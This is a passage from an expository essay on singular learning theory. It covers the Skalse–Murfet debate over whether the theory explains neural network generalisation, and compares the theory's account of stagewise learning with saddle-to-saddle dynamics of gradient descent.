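Murfet thought the theory nearly settled the first question, apart from doubts about the limit of infinite data, the use of SGD and the variance condition. He said it was "far from resolving" the second. He could cite exact results and bounds only for tanh, shallow ReLU and deep linear networks. He knew of no account of what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, or of what makes a data set "natural". But he argued that the theory at least reduces the second question to why L₀, λ and ν are low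 for neural networks on natural data sets.

Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism, put better than he had put it. He accepted that the reduction was useful, though he expected more from studying the parameter-function map directly. He thought the first question was not very mysterious. Classical theory guarantees that a learner which minimises its training error will generalise once it has on the order of d/ε² examples. Here ε is the tolerated error and d, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the model can label in every possible way. This guarantee is much weaker than Murfet's formula can be. For example, if d were 500,000 and ε were 0.1, the guarantee would require around 50 million images.

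### The popular posts

Skalse objected in particular to two introductions, Liam Carroll's *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* and Hoogland's *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*. Hoogland's included a chain of equivalences from complex singularities to fewer parameters, to simpler functions, to better generalisation. Skalse used the polynomial to challenge the step from fewer parameters to simpler functions.

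Murfet defended the technical content of both posts and said that Hoogland had listed many obstacles. But he conceded that readers could naturally conclude that the theory had solved the second question, and said he had met people who believed this. He wrote that, to the extent that the posts misled readers, they did "a disservice to the ongoing scientific work". Carroll answered that hardly anyone had heard of the theory at the time, so a title that attracted attention was justified. He also suggested that Skalse was really criticising the theory's proponents, since Watanabe makes no such claims about deep learning. Skalse agreed that the theorems were sound and said that he disputed only their significance for deep learning.

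### Simple relative to what?

Vaintrob replied that Skalse had conflated two kinds of complexity. He said that arguments in singular learning theory are always relative to a loss landscape and should be interpreted that way. He compared this to light, which takes a locally fastest path through a medium even when that path isn't the simplest. He added that predictions about the landscape can still be informative, citing his measurements with Nina Panickssery on modular addition. Skalse answered that such predictions imply nothing about generalisation without an assumption about the map.

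Murfet similarly distinguished the LLC from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Kolmogorov complexity is nearly an absolute measure, while the LLC measures how many more bits it takes to refine the parameters within one model. If the parameters are already within 1/n of the lowest loss, getting within 1/(n + 1) takes about 1.44·λ/n more bits. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* connects the LLC to description length in the same relative sense, counting the bits needed to describe the weights to someone who already has the architecture. This leaves out the bits needed to describe the architecture, which can contain a whole lookup table.

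Several defenders therefore tried to show that the two kinds of complexity agree in real networks. One called the polynomial pathological because its symmetries are the same almost everywhere, while a ReLU network has symmetries that depend on the function it computes. The graph of a small ReLU network with one input is a line made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them can slide without changing the function, so simpler functions leave the network's parameters more freedom to vary.

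Another commenter imagined data generated by a network with three hidden units and a learner with four. The learner can switch one unit off by setting either its incoming or its outgoing weights to zero, which leaves the other set free to vary. Data from a smaller network would therefore give the larger one a lower LLC. Skalse thought this amounted to assuming that the network's bias matches the world, and the commenter replied that it assumes only that small networks describe the world well. Both assumptions go beyond Watanabe's theorems. Skalse believed that a low LLC almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but he objected that the theory does not prove it.

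His own explanation has a similar gap. He holds that a random setting of a network's weights is exponentially more likely to produce a simple function than a complex one, and that SGD resembles sampling at random among the settings that fit the data. A commenter replied that every simple parameter-function map is biased against complex functions. If a function occupies a fraction 2⁻²⁰ of parameter space, one can specify it with about 20 bits plus a description of the map, so a function that needs far more bits cannot occupy so large a fraction. The same argument applies to the polynomial. Neither account explains why so few useful simple functions occupy only a tiny share of a neural network's parameter space.

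### What the agreement does to the stage experiments

Skalse and Murfet ended up agreeing about what the theory was likely to be useful for. Murfet thought its value lay in "understanding phase transitions and emergent structure", which might eventually lead back to generalisation. Skalse had written in the original post that phase shifts would be hard to study through the parameter-function map and that singular learning theory was a good candidate for studying them.

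Their agreement makes the experiments on stages more important. Explaining why neural networks generalise would have meant accounting for a fact already known, not predicting a new one. But the fact is major and well established, so explaining it could have supported the theory even if the work on stages had failed. Without that explanation, the case for applying the theory to real networks depends mostly on whether it describes training correctly, so the stages in which the LLC fell are more damaging to it.

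The polynomial does not undermine those experiments, because the free energy formula applies whether or not a low coefficient means a simple function. But it means that a rise in the LLC during a stage shows, at best, that the solution has become less degenerate. Researchers need other evidence, such as tests of what the network can do, to say that it has learned a more complex function.

### Is counting enough?

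Another objection is that the theory restates an older idea in harder mathematics. *My impression of singular learning theory* starts from the fact that a computer stores each weight with finite precision, so a network has finitely many settings, and one can count how many compute each function. A function that many settings compute is simple in this sense, and a learner that weighs settings by their loss will tend to find simple functions that fit the data. A commenter added that this idea goes back to the 1990s and needs no algebraic geometry.

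Murfet's side replied that the count would depend on how the computer stores numbers, and that nobody knows how to calculate it. They also said that the volume definition of the LLC is nearly the same idea and requires only calculus, although working out the LLC's exact value requires resolution of singularities.

Another reader offered a case where the two accounts seemed to differ, the earlier network a·b·x with loss a²b². Every setting with zero loss computes the same function, so a count by function cannot distinguish them, but the posterior gathers around the crossing at (0, 0). If both parameters lie between −1 and 1, about 42% of the settings with loss below one millionth have both parameters within 0.1 of zero, a square that makes up 1% of the area. The post's author replied that counting gives the same answer if one first rounds nearly zero functions to zero, and asked why it matters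 which weights the network has if they compute the same function. One reason is that training stops early and leaves small errors in the weights, which change the function less near the crossing. An error of 0.01 in each weight gives 0.0001x near (0, 0) but about 0.01x near (0, 1).

Skalse's post uses the loss min(|x|, |y|), whose best parameters form the same cross, to warn about such crossings. The corresponding share is only about 10% at any small tolerance, because the region does not widen at the centre. The theorem does not cover this loss because it has kinks, as the losses of ReLU networks do.

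The author also argued that if smoothness mattered, networks should have generalised worse as engineers moved to lower-precision numbers, but they had not. This is a fair point about the final function. However, as the author acknowledged, a single count at one precision does not show how volume changes with tolerance. That change produces the λ·log n term.

Even so, counting predicts much of what the stage experiments tested. If a region's volume adds a fixed term c to its free energy, the posterior moves when n·ΔL + Δc changes sign, so more data again favours a region with lower loss and smaller volume. In the earlier example, a difference of 405 in c would put the transition at 8,100 examples, just as an LLC difference of 45 does. A drop in loss together with a rise in complexity therefore supports both accounts. To favour singular learning theory over counting, researchers would have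 to show that the volume term grows with log n at the rate the LLC implies.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) extends the counting argument by directly estimating the volume around a trained network. Two regions with the same LLC can differ enormously in volume. The paper uses volume instead of the LLC in order to compare unrelated networks, including ones far from any minimum, and its method needs fewer samples than the usual LLC estimators.

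### Claims since 2025

Some writers still make the stronger claim. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, introduces the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* by stating that the theory "explains why neural networks generalize through degeneracy in loss landscapes". *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* attributes the failure of classical bounds to networks being singular. But Skalse's polynomial is singular too, so singularity alone can't explain why neural networks generalise well.

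Other work supplies some of what Murfet said was missing. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) extends the study of exact coefficients from deep linear networks to three-layer ReLU networks. It also cites earlier work that used such coefficients to explain double descent, in which test error falls again as a model grows past the size needed to fit its training data. These results concern neural networks specifically, although the architectures are far simpler than a transformer.

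*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives an upper bound on the prediction error of Bayesian learning with neural networks. Unlike the λ/n formula, the bound also holds when the new data come from a different distribution than the training data. The derivation connects singular learning theory with algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by program length, the standard Skalse had in mind. But the bound still covers only Bayesian learning. In a discussion of *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction*, a commenter doubts a related account because SGD searches locally and is typically a completely different algorithm from Bayesian learning.

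*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) describes the link between the LLC and generalisation as empirical so far, with no theoretical guarantee. This is compatible with Watanabe's theorem, which concerns the learning coefficient of the whole model and a learner that uses the whole posterior. No theorem converts an LLC estimate at the point where SGD stopped into an expected error on new data.

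## Do other theories of training predict the same stages?

In most of the experiments described so far, a network's loss fell in stages while its estimated LLC rose. This supports singular learning theory over another theory only if the other theory predicts something different. The main rival to singular learning theory is older, concerns gradient descent directly, and predicts much the same thing. According to this theory, a network that starts with small weights moves from one saddle of the loss landscape to another, which researchers call saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The loss levels off near each saddle and drops as the network leaves it.

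### Learning one pattern at a time

The clearest case is a linear network with two weight matrices. In 1989, Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik showed that the loss of such a network has no local minima other than its best solutions. The remaining critical points are saddles, where the network has learned only some of the patterns in its data. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli calculated how long gradient descent takes to learn each pattern.

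*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2019) uses the example of a network that learns facts about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In a slightly extended version, all four grow, the animals move and the plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The network has one input per item, four hidden units and one output for each of the seven properties.

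A singular value decomposition splits these facts into independent patterns, each with a strength s. The learned strength w of a pattern grows at the rate 2(s − w)w, the equation used earlier to compare SGD with a posterior. Growth is slow while w is tiny, fast in the middle and slow again near s. The next table shows when the network has half-learned each pattern, for two starting values w₀. The squared error, summed over all items and properties, starts at 12.

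| Pattern | Strength s | Time if w₀ = 0.001 | Time if w₀ = 0.000001 | Error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 5 |
| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 2 |
| Canary versus salmon, and oak versus rose | 1 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 0 |

Going from 10% to 90% of full strength takes a time of about 2.2/s, however small w₀ is. With the larger w₀, these rises overlap and the error falls fairly smoothly, while with the smaller one they separate, leaving plateaus between them. On the second plateau, the network has learned what animals have in common but can't tell them apart, so its output for "the salmon flies" is 0.5. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) gives the general result that, as the starting weights shrink towards zero, the time spent near each saddle grows logarithmically, while the move to the next saddle takes a roughly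 constant time.

Depth is essential for these stages. A linear network with a single matrix can compute the same functions, but it learns every pattern at the same relative rate, without plateaus. Singular learning theory also gives no reason to expect stages in this network, because the model is regular.

The calculation gives the order, size and timing of the drops in error without any constant fitted to the training run. In simulations, Saxe and colleagues found it a reasonable approximation for linear networks with small random starting weights and for nonlinear networks on the same task, though they warn that the nonlinear result probably depends on the task. Earlier simulations had already shown stages, so explaining them was an accommodation, but the learning times were a derived prediction, published almost ten years before the 2023 agenda. Learning in stages is therefore not evidence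 for singular learning theory over this account.

The free energy formula gives the same order for the four items, but less directly. If one treats the patterns not yet learned as exactly zero, Aoyagi's formula implies that each new pattern raises the LLC by 1.5. The posterior should therefore learn patterns in order of how much they reduce the error. With unit noise in the outputs, it would favour the strongest pattern from the start, add the second at about 9 examples and the last two at about 46. The free energy formula is unreliable with so few examples, and Vaintrob disputes treating weak patterns as zero. The calculation also doesn't give the number of training steps each change should take.

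### Stepwise learning in nonlinear networks

Most recent work on this theory studies gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps and no noise. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) extend the theory to several kinds of network. They measure complexity by the number of units the network effectively uses, where a unit may be a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head.

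These theories start from the fact that two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical, so a wide network can behave like a narrower one. A solution of the narrow network is also a critical point of the wide one, usually a saddle. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) describes the smallest case, in which two neurons first turn to point in the same direction, then grow together until they approach a saddle, and finally separate.

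Zhang and colleagues find two causes of the plateaus. In linear networks, the plateaus arise because the patterns in the data have different strengths. In a simplified attention network, they arise because some heads start with larger weights by chance. Suppose each head has a weight v that grows at the rate v². A weight that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at time 99, when one that started at 0.005 has only reached 0.0099. The first head has therefore learned something while the second head's weight is still close to zero.

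This difference led to predictions that they confirmed in simulations:

- Making all the patterns equally strong should remove every plateau except the first in a linear network, but only shorten the plateaus in the attention network.
- Adding units should shorten the plateaus in the attention network but have little effect in the linear one.
- A linear network that starts with large weights containing only a few patterns should improve immediately and reach its plateaus later. To their knowledge, nobody had observed this before.

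These predictions are derived from the theory and are more demanding than a forecast that complexity will rise. The free energy formula could account for equally strong patterns being learned together, but it can't produce the third prediction, because a posterior has no starting weights. The theory also implies that stages should generally be absent in networks with large random starting weights, and probably in two-layer networks that use the tanh function.

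*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) calculates the steps for a wider range of two-layer networks. It divides the neurons into active ones, which determine the current output, and dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero. During a plateau, each dormant neuron turns towards the direction that would best reduce the remaining error. The first to grow large enough becomes active, and the active neurons then adjust together until the loss levels off again.

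They apply this to modular addition, with each number represented by a shifted copy of one wave pattern. In their example, p is 20 and the pattern combines three frequencies with magnitudes 10, 5 and 2.5. The network should learn them in that order, lowering the loss by 5, then 1.25, then about 0.31, and simulations closely matched this. But the network trains on every possible sum, so the result doesn't explain grokking, which involves unseen sums. The rule also doesn't determine an order when the numbers are represented in the usual way, which gives every frequency the same magnitude.

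Berthier, Montanari and Zhou studied a very wide two-layer network learning an unknown function of one hidden direction in its input. The second layer trains 1/ε times faster than the first, with ε small. They conjectured that the network learns the constant part of the function in a time of order ε·log(1/ε) and the linear part in a time of order √ε·log(1/ε). If ε is 0.0001, these are about 0.0009 and 0.09. Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026) later proved both in *Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks*. They also found that the parts already learned affect how the quadratic part begins to form, an influence the earlier work had neglected.

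This precision is so far limited to simple networks. Kunin and colleagues prove that their procedure matches gradient flow only for one especially simple type of linear network. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) analyses the best way to leave the first saddle and shows that a single pattern dominates the weights of the deeper layers. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes a proof covering all of training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks. Nobody has used gradient flow to calculate that Hoogland and colleagues' language model should change at step 900.

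A less exact theory does predict some of what that model learned. Refinetti and colleagues argued in 2023 that networks learn simple statistics of their data before more complicated ones. For language, this suggests that a network should learn the frequencies of pairs of tokens before those of longer sequences, which is the order in the first two stages. Singular learning theory could give that order only after someone had measured the loss and LLC of both solutions. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that studying degeneracy could help extend the work on linear networks to transformers, and they don't present that work as a rival.

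### Other measures of the same transitions

Measures other than the LLC also change when a network acquires a new structure. In 2024, Angelica Chen and colleagues studied how masked language models, which are trained to fill in missing words, acquire syntax. They tracked two measures of complexity, Fisher information and intrinsic dimension. Fisher information, usually summarised by the trace of the Fisher matrix, measures how strongly the network's predictions respond to small changes in its weights. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many numbers are needed to describe the network's internal activity. For example, if its activity vectors have 768 entries but all lie on a curve, their intrinsic dimension is 1.

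In theory, the LLC has the same advantage over Fisher information as over the Hessian, because Fisher information can't distinguish a weight that has only higher-order effects from one that has none. Intrinsic dimension describes the activity that the inputs produce, while the other measures describe the effect of changing the weights, so it can miss degeneracy that leaves the activity unchanged.

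This difference doesn't show that the LLC finds transitions the others miss. To show that, researchers would have to calculate all three in the same training runs and check any disagreement by other means. The closest comparison so far is between the LLC and curvature in the regression transformer. The two curves had different turning points, but nobody had an independent list of the real transitions to check them against.

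In the syntax study, as Barez and colleagues describe it, attention heads that follow grammatical relations formed during a sharp drop in the loss, before the models improved on a grammar test. Suppressing this attention pattern delayed the improvement, which is better evidence that the structure mattered than a match between two curves.

Researchers who know which mechanism a network learns can track it with a progress measure, a quantity that changes gradually as that mechanism forms. For modular addition, Neel Nanda and colleagues first worked out how a trained network used frequencies to add, then looked for that mechanism at earlier points in training. They found that it grew steadily during the long plateau before the network succeeded on new sums. The LLC was not as clear an early sign in Panickssery and Vaintrob's experiment, and in Cullen and colleagues' runs it peaked without showing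 which mechanism was forming.

A progress measure requires a finished network that someone has already understood. The LLC doesn't require this, so it could help reveal the multigram circuit. Other methods also work without a known mechanism. Barez and colleagues describe one that divides training into phases by fitting a statistical model to several ordinary measurements, and another that groups examples whose losses fall at similar times. None of the transformer studies discussed here compared the stage boundaries found with the LLC to the results of these methods.

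### Where the predictions differ

The next table compares the free energy formula with the two theories of gradient descent. "Permits" means the theory is compatible with the observation but gives no particular reason to expect it.

| Phenomenon | Free energy formula | Saddle-to-saddle dynamics | Simple statistics first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss falls in steps | Permits; predicts steps if suitable losses and LLCs are known | Predicts, in suitable networks with small starting weights | Permits |
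| Complexity rises as loss falls | Predicts, if constants are small | Predicts, counting effective units | Predicts, counting the complexity of the statistics |
| Complexity falls | Leading terms exclude; large enough constants permit | Permits while loss falls; excludes at constant loss without noise | Permits |
| Order of solutions | Predicts, once their losses and LLCs are known | Predicts from the data and starting weights in solved cases | Predicts only a general order |
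| Timing | Predicts in examples; permits any timing in SGD steps | Predicts in solved cases | Permits any timing |

The second row shows why a rising LLC is weak evidence for singular learning theory in particular. On the third row, saddle-to-saddle dynamics is somewhat less restrictive than the free energy formula. Kunin and colleagues note that active neurons can become dormant again, so complexity can fall while the loss is also falling. But gradient flow stops at a minimum, so it can't keep simplifying a network whose loss no longer changes, though the noise in SGD could.

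Training the regression transformer on the same large set of problems at every step, instead of random batches, would help distinguish these explanations. If the late fall in the LLC disappeared, noise would be the likely cause. If it still occurred, along with a slow fall in the loss, ordinary gradient descent could be enough to explain it.

Another test would be to change the scale of the starting weights while keeping the data and network the same. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics predicts that smaller weights lengthen the plateaus and that large random ones blur or remove them. Changing the scale wouldn't affect the posterior. If the boundaries found with the LLC moved or vanished as saddle-to-saddle dynamics predicts, the free energy formula could still describe the solutions, but it wouldn't explain why training passes through them in distinct stages.

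A stricter comparison needs a task for which the theories predict different orders. They predict the same order for the canary and the oak because every pattern adds the same amount to the LLC. Researchers could look for a small network in which the stronger pattern adds much more to the LLC than the weaker one. They could then calculate which pattern should be learned first under each theory, including the constants in the free energy, and publish both predictions before training.

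Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment is the best existing candidate for a result that favours singular learning theory. Adding almost-nested samples raised the LLC of the Nested rule, and all 100 new networks learned Equal-Count. No one has yet derived a forecast for those networks from the theories of gradient descent, so it is unclear whether those theories would have predicted the same outcome.
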